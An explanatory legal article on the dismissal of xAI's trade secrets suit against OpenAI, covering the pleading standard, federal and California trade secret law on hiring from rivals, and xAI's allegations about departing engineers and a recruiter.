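# Why Judge Lin found that xAI's complaint did not plead misconduct by OpenAI

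## What was the case about, and what does a court ask on a motion to dismiss?

*X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc.* is a trade secrets lawsuit between two American artificial intelligence companies. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in San Francisco in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a corrected complaint. She dismissed the case for good on 15 June. Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Brittain's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* places the case within a broader legal battle between Musk and OpenAI. Musk's better-known suit, over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, was separate. A jury in Oakland rejected it because Musk had filed too late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes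 for OpenAI*.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Misappropriation means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using someone else's trade secret. xAI brought its main claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), the federal statute that lets owners sue over misappropriation, and added a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

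According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), the dispute arose from the departures of eight engineers and executives who left xAI in quick succession in mid-2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI accused two of them, the engineers Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying its source code before they left. It alleged less about the other six, and for two of those six it described no specific act beyond changing jobs.

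xAI saw a plan in this. It called the hires a "hiring spree" meant to get at its proprietary information, a phrase that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) picked out of the original complaint. OpenAI saw people fleeing a bad workplace. In its formal answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) blamed Musk's management style, an unmanageable work schedule and doubts about xAI's future, and pointed out that xAI's general counsel and one of its founding engineers had quit within months of each other without joining OpenAI. It also denied having any interest in other companies' secrets. No court has tried these facts, so xAI's account of what Li, Fraiture, their colleagues and OpenAI's recruiter did remains allegation, unproven.

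### From the first suit to the appeal

- 28 August 2025: xAI sued Li alone. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) contained four claims against him: breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation under the DTSA, violation of a California law on computer access, and fraud.
- 24 September 2025: xAI sued OpenAI in a separate case, with a DTSA claim and two state-law claims, one for intentional interference and one under the UCL.
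- 2 October 2025: OpenAI filed its answer and its first request to have the case thrown out, OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025).
- Mid-October 2025: xAI replaced its complaint with a first amended complaint, 34 pages long with exhibits. On 28 October the court confirmed that the change had made OpenAI's motion moot, as the law firm commentary in Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* records. OpenAI then filed a new motion against the new text.
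- 30 January 2026: Lin set out her provisional views in a four-page tentative notice, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). She was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion in full, with leave to amend.
- 3 February 2026: Lin heard the lawyers. xAI's team tried to change her mind by arguing that the allegations showed a loose pattern, according to Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI*. (Courthouse News Service gives this as the date on which xAI sued, which is a mistake.)
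- 24 February 2026: Lin dismissed the first amended complaint and gave xAI until 17 March to file another.
- 9 March 2026: Lin refused xAI a six-month pause in which to investigate, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. xAI filed its second amended complaint later that month.
- 15 June 2026: Lin dismissed the second amended complaint without leave to amend. By the account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.
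- 24 August 2026: MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) published xAI's opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

### What Judge Lin held in February

Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reproduces the central passage of the 15-page February order. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote. She found no alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI acquired, disclosed or used xAI's secrets, or induced the departing employees to take them. xAI also had not alleged facts suggesting that any of the employees used stolen material once they worked at OpenAI. Such use might have made OpenAI liable as their employer. The UCL claim failed too, because it was based on the same alleged misappropriation.

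Lin added that xAI might have a misappropriation claim against "a couple of its former employees", presumably Li and Fraiture, the two whom xAI accused of copying source code. But xAI had not sued any employee in this case. It had sued only OpenAI (a nonprofit and two affiliated companies, which the judge treated as one), and a good claim against an engineer is not by itself a claim against the company that recruits him.

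### The test: facts, conclusions and plausible inference

A plaintiff opens a civil case by filing a complaint, which states what happened and why the law provides a remedy. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, do not amount to a legal claim.

The modern test comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the big regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete in one another's territories. Each company had largely stayed out of its neighbours' areas, but the customers had no facts about an agreement, and the behaviour made just as much sense if each company had made that decision on its own. The Court held that this was not enough. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) confirmed that the rule applies to all federal civil cases.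 Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom the US government had detained after the attacks of September 2001, sued the former attorney general and the director of the FBI over his treatment. He asserted that both men had knowingly approved a policy of harsh detention because of religion and national origin. The Court gave that unsupported assertion no weight and found that his remaining facts did not connect the two officials to a discriminatory purpose.

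A judge applying these cases first sets aside the complaint's conclusions, meaning statements that merely assert that the defendant broke the law. The judge then takes the remaining factual allegations as true, reads them in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether they support a plausible inference that this defendant is liable. The plaintiff need not show that its version is probably true, but it does need "more than the mere possibility of misconduct", a phrase from *Iqbal* that OpenAI quoted in its October motion.

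Two statements from xAI's pleadings, in paraphrase, show the difference:

- Conclusory: OpenAI acquired xAI's trade secrets through improper means.
- Factual: Li downloaded xAI's source code during the period when OpenAI was recruiting him.

The conclusory statement comes from xAI's original September complaint and repeats the wording of the statute with OpenAI's name added. Nobody could check it, because it contains no date, person or act. xAI also made it "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. Lawyers may plead that way, but the phrase does not turn a conclusion into a fact. The factual statement is the kind a judge must accept as true at this stage, but it describes what Li did, and the judge still has to connect Li's download to something OpenAI did.

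The telephone case is a fair comparison because the facts here also fit two explanations. If several people leave one company for a rival at about the same time, some of them with files they should not have had, the rival could have organised a theft, or it could have been hiring hard while a few recruits behaved badly on their own. Facts that fit both explanations equally well show only that the plaintiff's claim is possible, and the claim must be plausible to survive a motion to dismiss.

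A court deciding a motion to dismiss takes the complaint's factual allegations as true, even if the defendant denies them. xAI alleged that Li disclosed its secrets to OpenAI in a presentation during his job interviews. OpenAI replied in its October motion that discovery would show "unequivocally" that the presentation never happened. (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.) Lin did not rely on that denial in her tentative notice and analysed the allegation as though Li had given the presentation. xAI still lost the point, because it had alleged no facts from which she could infer that OpenAI knew the information was an xAI trade secret or that Li had acquired it improperly.

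The test is hard for a plaintiff to meet when the proof, if it exists, is in the defendant's files, because the judge normally rules before discovery has produced anything. xAI's lawyers argued at the February hearing that they could not expect to have evidence of OpenAI urging the copying until discovery, and that their theory was plausible without it. Lin did not accept that, even on a reading favourable to xAI. The Supreme Court had said in *Iqbal* that a plaintiff with nothing but conclusions does not get discovery. When xAI asked in March for six months to investigate, Lin replied, in Bloomberg Law's summary, that it should have looked into the facts sufficiently before it sued.

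### What a dismissal decides

In granting the motion to dismiss, Judge Lin ruled only on xAI's first amended complaint. She decided that its allegations, even if true, did not describe a wrong by OpenAI. She heard no witnesses and weighed no evidence, so she did not find that OpenAI was innocent or that the employees took nothing.

Because the court assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, its wording can mislead readers in both directions. When Lin wrote in the February order, "Yes, several employees took its confidential information," she was restating xAI's allegation, though out of context the line looks like a finding of theft. When she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", which appears in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she was describing xAI's pleading, not clearing OpenAI. Press reports tend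 to use the language of proof. The Daily Journal wrote in February that xAI "couldn't provide evidence", and Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reported in June that Musk and xAI had "again failed to prove" their case. xAI did not have to prove anything at this stage, but it did have to allege enough, and it had not.

What Li took is a question for the other lawsuit. After a hearing in that case on 2 September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) found that xAI's evidence justified a temporary restraining order and ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for forensic examination. That finding is provisional, made quickly to prevent harm, and is not a verdict. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Li has also said in court filings that federal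 prosecutors are investigating him. Neither that lawsuit nor the investigation depends on whether xAI had a claim against OpenAI.

The February dismissal came with leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected complaint, so the case stayed open and xAI could try again with more facts. According to *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026), xAI could fix the deficiencies Lin had identified, but could not add new claims or new parties without asking her again. So it could not make Fraiture a defendant without her permission.

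In June, Lin dismissed the case without leave to amend. Judges refuse leave when they think another attempt could not succeed, and *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit* (Swift, 2026) reported that Lin called further amendment "futile". Such an order ends the case in the trial court and bars the plaintiff from filing the same claims again. It also allows an appeal, which a dismissal with leave ordinarily does not. Lin ruled that xAI's allegations, even if true, did not state a claim against OpenAI, without deciding what had happened at either company.

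The news articles of September 2025, including Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025), summarise xAI's original complaint, not the one Lin dismissed in February. Lin never ruled on whether the original stated a claim. An amended complaint replaces the earlier one entirely, and by January 2026 the interference claim was gone, leaving only the DTSA and UCL claims for her to consider. OpenAI's October motion also responds to the original complaint, so its paragraph references do not match those in Lin's notice. For instance, Li's alleged interview presentation is in paragraph 51 of the original and paragraph 55 of the complaint she dismissed.

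## When does US law hold an employer liable for secrets that a recruit took?

The DTSA has no special rule for companies that hire from a competitor. A former employer's claim depends on whether the new employer's conduct meets the general definitions that apply to everyone. Those definitions are in the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), cited as 18 U.S.C. § 1839.

### Trade secret, misappropriation and improper means

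Under § 1839(3), almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret, including source code, formulas, designs and plans, whether or not anyone has written it down. The owner need only take "reasonable" measures to keep it secret, and its economic value may be actual or potential. It must not be generally known to people who could profit from it, and they must not be able to find it out readily by proper means. Before 2016, the definition referred to what "the public" knew. Since Congress changed the wording, a training technique that every AI company already knows does not qualify, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

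Section 1839(5) defines misappropriation. Wallace (2020), in *Attia v. Google*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, divided it into three forms: acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it by improper means; disclosing a secret without the owner's consent; and using it without consent. Judge Lin began the legal analysis in her tentative notice with that passage. It is a handy summary, but it shortens the statute. Disclosure or use without consent is misappropriation only if one of these is also true:

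- The person used improper means to learn the secret.
- At the time of the disclosure or use, the person knew or had reason to know that the secret came through someone who had used improper means, or through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy.
- At that time, the person knew or had reason to know that they had learned the secret in circumstances that imposed a duty to protect it or limit its use.
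- The person learned the secret by accident or mistake, and knew or had reason to know this, and that it was a trade secret, before materially changing position.

"Reason to know" covers someone who does not know but has facts that should make the truth apparent. A company's knowledge comes from its people, so courts in hiring cases usually examine what a particular recruiter, interviewer or manager knew, and when. On this basis, OpenAI objected in its October motion that the complaint did not specify who had received Li's alleged interview presentation or whether that person had the technical experience to recognise confidential material.

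Eli Attia, the architect who sued Google, lost on the more basic ground that his technology was no longer secret. He had shared a building-design technology with Google during a joint project. With his permission, Google filed patent applications describing it, which the patent office published in 2012. Attia alleged that Google then pushed him out and built a new venture on his work. The Ninth Circuit held that publication had ended the secrecy, and a DTSA claim requires a trade secret regardless of the defendant's conduct.

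Section 1839(6) defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy". An engineer who copies code in breach of a confidentiality agreement uses improper means, and so does a company that persuades the engineer to do it. The definition excludes reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works), independent derivation, and any other lawful way of getting information. If OpenAI's researchers had arrived at one of xAI's techniques on their own, xAI would have no claim over it.

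### Four routes to the hiring company

A DTSA plaintiff must allege that it owns a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. When the defendant hired someone who took the secret, the plaintiff can try to show misappropriation in four ways.

| Route | What the former employer must allege, besides a protected trade secret |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | The company obtained the secret. Someone had got it by improper means. The company knew or had reason to know that. |
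| Inducement | The employee owed a duty of secrecy. Someone acting for the company told or encouraged the employee to take or reveal the secret. The employee did so. |
| The company's own disclosure or use | The company disclosed or used the secret without consent. It had used improper means itself, or at that time it knew or had reason to know of the secret's tainted source. |
| Vicarious liability | The employee used the secret after joining the company, within the scope of the job, and at least partly for the company's benefit. |

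A company can be directly liable for its own conduct, which includes acquiring trade secrets, inducing their misappropriation, and disclosing or using them. It can also be vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work.

When a company is accused of acquiring a trade secret, the difficulty is usually showing what it knew, because the person who brought the secret may not mention where it came from. OpenAI relied on *Navigation Holdings v. Molavi* (2020), in which a federal court in northern California held that the defendant must have had reason to know both that the information was a trade secret and that the person passing it on had acquired it improperly or was breaking a confidence. Whether a company "acquires" a secret that someone gives it unasked (passive receipt) is a separate question, which became important after xAI amended its complaint.

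The statute mentions inducement only in its list of improper means, and misappropriation still requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret. Read literally, the statute leaves some doubt about whether a company is liable if it urges a theft but never receives the file. Lin did not treat that as an obstacle in her tentative notice for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She treated inducement as an alternative to acquisition, disclosure or use by OpenAI itself, and considered all of them under direct liability.

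A company does not induce a theft merely by profiting from it. In *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino* (2020), another case that OpenAI cited, the plaintiff alleged that a competitor had directed departing employees to take its secrets. The court found no specific facts to support this allegation. It reasoned that the employees could have taken the secrets without the competitor's knowledge, even if the competitor benefited later, and that the pay arrangements the plaintiff called an incentive to steal looked rational on their face.

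A company's liability for its own disclosure or use of a secret depends partly on what it knew "at the time of disclosure or use". A company that received a secret innocently can therefore become liable if it keeps using the secret after learning that it was wrongly taken. A detailed letter from the recruit's former employer may be enough to give the company that knowledge.

Vicarious liability does not require the employer to know about the use of the secrets. Lin's notice applied the rule that the use must fall within the scope of employment and at least partly benefit the employer, "though the employer may forbid it". If an employee stole secrets before joining, the new employer is not vicariously liable unless the employee then uses them.

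### Why hiring a competitor's staff is not enough

Recruiting from a rival is not enough to make a company liable by any of these routes. Engineers who change jobs take their experience with them, and California law gives them broad freedom to use it.

The main modern case is *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020). Hooked was a start-up whose app recommended other apps. Apple discussed buying it, the talks failed, and Apple hired three of its engineers, including the chief technology officer. Hooked sued under the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA), the state counterpart of the DTSA, and had considerable evidence. According to Mann-O'Halloran and Miller's *As A Reminder That California Has Rejected The Doctrine Of Inevitable Disclosure*, the engineers did similar work at Apple, and within weeks of arriving one of them produced a detailed plan for a recommendation system much like Hooked's.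 An expert found the two companies' source code similar. The former chief technology officer had also kept Hooked's technical information and opened it while working at Apple, according to Proskauer's *Failing to Take Proper Precautions Hooked Media Lets Trade Secret Misappropriation Claim*.

The California Court of Appeal ruled for Apple anyway. Apple "was free to hire any of Hooked's employees at any time", and the evidence suggested only that the engineers had used knowledge and skills from their old jobs, which state policy allows. An employee's "mere possession" of trade secrets was not enough to make Apple liable. Unlike xAI, Hooked lost at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence the parties have gathered and decides whether a trial is needed.

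Engineers are free to use their general skill at a new job, but they can still misappropriate a secret formula by writing it out from memory, because the DTSA's definition of a trade secret covers intangible information. The former employer has to identify such a secret and allege facts about its use, and cannot rely on the engineer's general knowledge alone.

California also protects an employee's move to a competitor. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, including most noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after they leave. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* notes an exception for the sale of a business or partnership interest, but this does not help a company trying to keep its engineers.

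In many other states, an employer without a noncompete agreement can try the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. Under this doctrine, a court can bar a departing employee from a similar job at a direct competitor if the employee would inevitably use or disclose the old employer's secrets there. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), which FindLaw's *California Court Rejects “Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine” But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief* describes. William Redmond, a general sales manager at Pepsi, accepted a similar position at Quaker Oats, whose Gatorade competed with Pepsi's sports drink. Pepsi did not claim that Redmond or Quaker had stolen anything. It argued that Redmond knew its pricing and marketing plans and could not help relying on them. The federal appeals court in Chicago, applying Illinois law, agreed and upheld an order keeping Redmond out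 of the Quaker job for six months. The court was also influenced by its view that Redmond and Quaker had not been candid.

The California Court of Appeal rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Doug Whyte managed Schlage's lock sales to The Home Depot, which accounted for 38 percent of the company's sales. The president of Kwikset, a fierce competitor, decided that Whyte "was killing my team" and hired him for substantially the same work. Whyte had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. Schlage accused him of taking secrets, which he denied, and the trial judge refused an injunction. The appeal court had "serious concerns" about some of the evidence but deferred to the trial judge's view of it. The court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would give Schlage an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete", turning Whyte's promise of confidentiality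 into a promise not to take the job, without his consent.

California's rejection of the doctrine put the state in the minority. The *Whyte* court itself found in 2002 that most jurisdictions that had considered the doctrine had adopted some form of it, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) still described courts in "many jurisdictions" as applying it.

Beck Reed Riden presents the February dismissal of xAI's suit as a product of California's position, which explains why xAI could not ask the judge to infer use from the similarity between its engineers' old and new jobs. But suing in a state that allows that inference would probably have solved only part of xAI's problem, because xAI accused OpenAI of misappropriation that had already happened. Pepsi won a temporary order about a future job, so the court did not need to find that Quaker had already acquired or used a secret.

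Under the DTSA, 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(A), a court's order also may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". The court may place conditions on the new job only if it bases them on "evidence of threatened misappropriation and not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on work, such as California's § 16600.

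An employer in California can still get an injunction against threatened misappropriation if it has evidence of a threat. FindLaw's article argues that this differs little from inevitable disclosure, because employers use much the same evidence for both, namely that the jobs have similar duties, the companies compete closely, and the employee was not straightforward about leaving. *Whyte* partly supports that argument, because the appeal court would probably have upheld an injunction if the trial judge had believed Schlage's account of what Whyte took.

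*Hooked Media* and *Whyte* are state-law decisions, while xAI's main claim was federal. Their reasoning carries over largely because the statutes are so similar. CUTSA follows a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and the Ninth Circuit observed in *Attia* that Congress regarded the DTSA as similar to the model law. OpenAI's motion cited several federal decisions from northern California with similar reasoning. In *Apple v. Rivos* (2023), the court refused to infer from a former Apple employee's possession of information that he had disclosed or used it at a new job.

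Lin wrote in her tentative notice that possession should not be enough, because an employer could otherwise be sued whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken confidential files from their last job, even with no sign that anyone had used them. She described xAI's position on Fraiture, who allegedly copied source code about a month before he started at OpenAI, as "a hair's breadth away" from liability for mere possession.

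A company can face legal claims over how it recruits. Proskauer's *Employer May Pursue Multiple Claims Against Competitor for Raiding Employees and Customers* (2026) reports on *Guild Mortgage v. CrossCountry Mortgage*, in which Guild accused CrossCountry of conspiring for 18 months with Guild's own employees to "gut" its branch in Kirkland, Washington. The employees allegedly copied customer and borrower data, and then virtually all of them resigned. The trial court dismissed Guild's claims, including interference with contract, unfair competition and aiding wrongful conduct, ruling that CUTSA displaces other state civil claims based on misappropriation of trade secrets. The Court of Appeal reversed in 2026, stressing that the employees had owed Guild an "undivided duty of loyalty" while they worked there.

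Guild's complaint described a wrong that went beyond taking secrets. By contrast, Lin's notice said she viewed xAI's UCL claim as displaced by CUTSA because xAI gave no reason, other than the alleged pursuit of trade secrets, why the hiring harmed competition.

### An invented case: one engineer and one file

Suppose Priya is an engineer at Alder, an AI company in California. She has signed a confidentiality agreement. The code that schedules Alder's training runs is a trade secret, and Alder tightly restricts access to it. Birch, a competitor, offers her a job, and she accepts.

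1. Before leaving, Priya copies the code to her own drive. Nobody at Birch knows. Alder has a claim against Priya, who acquired the code by breaching her duty of secrecy. It has no claim against Birch, which has not received the code, encouraged the copying or used anything. Birch does not even employ her yet.

2. Priya starts at Birch in a similar role, with the drive in a drawer at home. Birch now employs someone who possesses a stolen secret, but there is still no use, so vicarious liability fails. In a state that accepts inevitable disclosure, Alder might ask a court to keep her out of the role for a while. In California it would need evidence that she threatened to use or disclose the code.

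3. She loads the code onto her Birch laptop and reads through it. Alder can now argue that she is using it at work, though *Hooked Media* is a warning, since Apple escaped liability after its new employee opened old files on the job. Birch's position is less comfortable all the same. Proskauer's *Applied Med. Distribution Corp. v. Jarrells* (2024) describes a real employee who moved a folder named "Good Stuff" by thumb drive to a computer issued by his new employer, Bruin Biometrics. A jury found the employee liable for misappropriation but awarded no damages, and the trial court issued a permanent injunction against both him and Bruin.

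4. Priya pastes part of the code into Birch's own scheduling software, to get a project finished. Birch is now vicariously liable. She used the secret in the course of her job and for Birch's benefit. It does not matter that her managers know nothing about it, or that Birch told her in writing not to bring anything from Alder. Mann-O'Halloran and Miller recommend such written instructions to new employers, and they would help Birch to answer a charge of inducement, but they do not cancel an employee's use.

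5. Alder's lawyers write to Birch, setting the two pieces of code side by side. Birch's head of engineering reads the letter, sees that they match, and leaves the software running. Birch now has reason to know where the code came from, and each further use is its own misappropriation. It is directly liable as well.

6. Alder discovers that in her first week Priya had sent the complete file to her manager, who had asked for it, with a note explaining that it was Alder's and that she was not supposed to have it. The manager accepted it on Birch's behalf. That is acquisition with knowledge. Birch would be liable for it even if nobody had ever put a line of the code into its software.

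7. Finally, Alder finds a message that Birch's recruiter sent before Priya copied anything: "Bring the scheduler code with you." This is inducement, and it changes the picture from the beginning. On the approach in Lin's notice, Alder could have sued Birch over the copying in step 1, before Priya's first day at work and without any evidence that Birch had received or used the file.

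## What did xAI say the eight employees and OpenAI's recruiter had done?

xAI did not claim to have a message from OpenAI's recruiter as plain as "Bring the scheduler code with you." Its main allegation was that the engineers Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture copied its source code at about the time they were talking to the same recruiter.

In its original complaint, xAI alleged that all eight departures were part of a "strategic campaign" by OpenAI to hire people who knew xAI's source code or how it launched data centres, and then to induce them to break their duties of confidentiality, Courthouse News Service reported. According to Bloomberg Law, xAI alleged that OpenAI chose Li and Fraiture because they had access to the code, and that it used generous pay to entice them to steal it.

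The table lists what xAI alleged about each person in its first amended complaint, which Judge Lin dismissed in February. It draws mainly on her tentative notice for the US District Court for the Northern District of California and on press reports of the February order. The exact dates for Li come from xAI's earlier complaints. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and AirDrop is Apple's feature for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices.

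| Employee | What the person allegedly took or did | When | Alleged contact with OpenAI | Alleged conduct after joining OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account; disclosed xAI secrets in an interview presentation | Presentation on 13 July 2025, upload on 25 July | Interviews; Signal messages and a cloud-storage link from the recruiter; a job offer, which OpenAI later withdrew | None, because he never worked there |
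| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Sent source code by AirDrop to a personal device; took a video of Musk discussing nonpublic information | One day after accepting OpenAI's offer, about a month before starting | Signal messages with the same recruiter; a job offer | Worked in a similar role; no specific use of the code or video |
| Senior finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked him for an exit certification | While leaving xAI | None specified, though xAI originally alleged a "corrupt bargain" | No specific act |
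| Two employees | Kept xAI work chats on personal devices and shared information from them with an unnamed third party | After leaving xAI | None specified | None specified, unless the sharing came after they joined |
| One employee | Tried and failed to open internal xAI information about data centres | After starting at OpenAI | None specified | The failed attempt |
| Two employees | No specific act | Left in mid-2025 | None specified beyond taking the job | None specified |

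### Xuechen Li

Most of the detail about Li comes from the separate lawsuit that xAI filed against him in August 2025. He joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, and had access to components across all of xAI's technology. In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares in two sales. He received the money from the second sale on 25 July.

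xAI alleged that on the same day, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI with a start date of 19 August. On 1 August, his last day, he signed xAI's standard certificate for departing employees, which states that the signer has searched for and returned all company documents.

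xAI also alleged that Li had confessed. By its account he admitted in a handwritten document, and again in meetings, that he had taken the material and tried to hide it, each time with his lawyer present. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence against Li, but a confession to copying files does not establish that anyone at OpenAI asked for them.

xAI separately alleged, on information and belief, that Li gave what it called an "apparent" interview presentation. Its original complaint dated the presentation to 13 July, twelve days before the alleged upload on 25 July, so Li could not have presented from that copy, though he could still have talked about things he knew from his job. OpenAI denies that the presentation took place, and objected in its October motion that xAI had not identified a single trade secret in it.

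xAI alleged that OpenAI received trade secrets through the presentation, but it alleged no facts showing that the source code Li uploaded twelve days later ever reached OpenAI. In her notice, Lin described the amended complaint as alleging that Li disclosed xAI's trade secrets to OpenAI in the interview process. OpenAI's own motion also quotes xAI's allegation that Li "actually shared" trade secrets during the presentation. However, OpenAI's answer, filed on the same day as the motion, asserted that xAI did not allege, "even on information and belief", any evidence of disclosure to OpenAI. Tishler likewise wrote in March 2026 that xAI did not allege that OpenAI received any of its secrets.

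Accounts also differ on whether Li started work at OpenAI. The court papers, which are the better authority, agree that he did not. Lin, summarising the amended complaint, wrote that "Li never worked at OpenAI," and OpenAI cited xAI's original complaint for the same fact. Beck Reed Riden's article on the amended complaint described Li opening his personal accounts from OpenAI's network, and OpenAI learning about the files while onboarding him. Tishler, who wrote that earlier article, stated in March that Li never began the job.

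Li's planned start date, 19 August, may have caused some of the confusion, because it had already passed when xAI obtained its restraining order against him on 2 September. According to Tishler, the order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI then revoked the offer.

### The recruiter

xAI's allegations about OpenAI itself rested largely on one recruiter. In the amended complaint it alleged that she communicated with Li over Signal and used cloud-based storage. It also alleged that she replied "nw!" to something Li had told her, at around the time of one of his downloads. The abbreviation can stand for "no worries" or "no way", and Lin's notice treats it as a positive reaction. xAI did not allege what Li had told her, so nobody reading the complaint could tell what she was reacting to.

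The original complaint had a more pointed sequence, which OpenAI summarised in its court papers:

1. On 24 July the recruiter told Li over Signal that she was sending him a link. xAI believed that it led to a cloud storage location.
2. On 25 July Li uploaded xAI's source code to a "personal cloud account".
3. He later downloaded the code from that account to his own laptop, and had further talks with the recruiter.

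The account in step 2 was Li's own. As OpenAI pointed out in its motion, xAI never alleged that Li had uploaded the code or anything else to the location behind the recruiter's link.

In its answer, OpenAI said that the link led to a standard recruiting portal containing documents about the benefits and pay that would come with any future offer. It said Li could not upload or download files there. To support this account, OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails and the contents of the portal, though nobody has yet tested these documents in court. It accused xAI of leaving them out on purpose, since xAI had access to Li's email.

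The timing of Li's job offer is less clear. OpenAI said xAI alleged that Li downloaded the code after accepting an offer. But OpenAI also said the recruiter sent him an updated link "with the offer" a few days after the 24 July link, so the offer documents would have arrived after the upload on the 25th. Perhaps Li had agreed to join before the documents arrived, or OpenAI meant his later download to the laptop. Lin wrote only that Li downloaded the code while OpenAI was recruiting him, which is true either way.

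Fraiture dealt with the same recruiter, which Lin mentions in her February order but not in her notice. In a passage the Daily Journal quotes, she wrote that two employees had communicated with "the same OpenAI recruiter using an encrypted messaging application" around the time they took the material and were exploring a move. She held that these contacts did not support a plausible inference that OpenAI encouraged the copying.

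### Jimmy Fraiture

Unlike Li, Fraiture went to work for OpenAI. xAI alleged that the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, he used AirDrop to send xAI's source code to a personal device. He started at OpenAI in a similar role about a month later.

xAI also accused him of taking a video of Musk. Courthouse News Service described it as a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed the company's future plans, its product roadmap and its commercial contracts. This would be business information rather than code, but the DTSA can protect that too.

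Of the two engineers, only Fraiture could have used the code in a job at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's October motion, xAI's own original complaint alleged that Fraiture deleted the code from his device while he was still on xAI's payroll. He was then on garden leave, a period in which a departing employee is paid but stays away from work. OpenAI argued that he could not have used code at OpenAI that he had deleted before he arrived. Lin did not mention the deletion in her notice, and she did not need to. In her February order, quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), she noted that an employee whose circumstances match Fraiture's had joined OpenAI, but that xAI had not accused him of using its secrets there.

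### The other six

The senior finance executive worked at xAI for three months. The only allegation against him that Lin's notice describes from the amended complaint is that he reacted with hostility when xAI asked him for a certification as he was leaving.

The form that xAI attached to its complaint against Li suggests what such a certification involves. The employee confirms that he has returned all company documents, and promises to hand over and then delete any confidential information on his personal systems. He also agrees to give xAI access to those systems, on reasonable request, so that it can check. An employee might refuse because he has taken files, or because he doesn't want a former employer looking through his computer. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that the employee allegedly refused after he had left, while Lin's notice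 describes hostility during his departure.

xAI had originally accused this executive of quitting as part of a "corrupt bargain" to exploit its confidential information for OpenAI's benefit. OpenAI gave a very different story in its answer. It said that he left because he would not take part in unlawful activity he had seen at xAI, and that he had recently filed an arbitration demand about it. He had also lacked the information and the control over finances that his job required. By OpenAI's account he had no contact with the company while he worked at xAI, and the two connected only several weeks after he left. If that is right, there was nobody at OpenAI for him to strike a bargain with when he resigned. His accusations against xAI are as unproven as xAI's accusations against him.

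Two other employees allegedly admitted that they still had work chats from xAI on their own devices after they left, and that they had passed information from these chats to an unnamed third party. xAI did not identify OpenAI as the recipient. Lin's notice mentions two employees who shared information, and Engadget mentions two who kept chats, but Courthouse News Service's report on the February order makes clear that they are the same two people.

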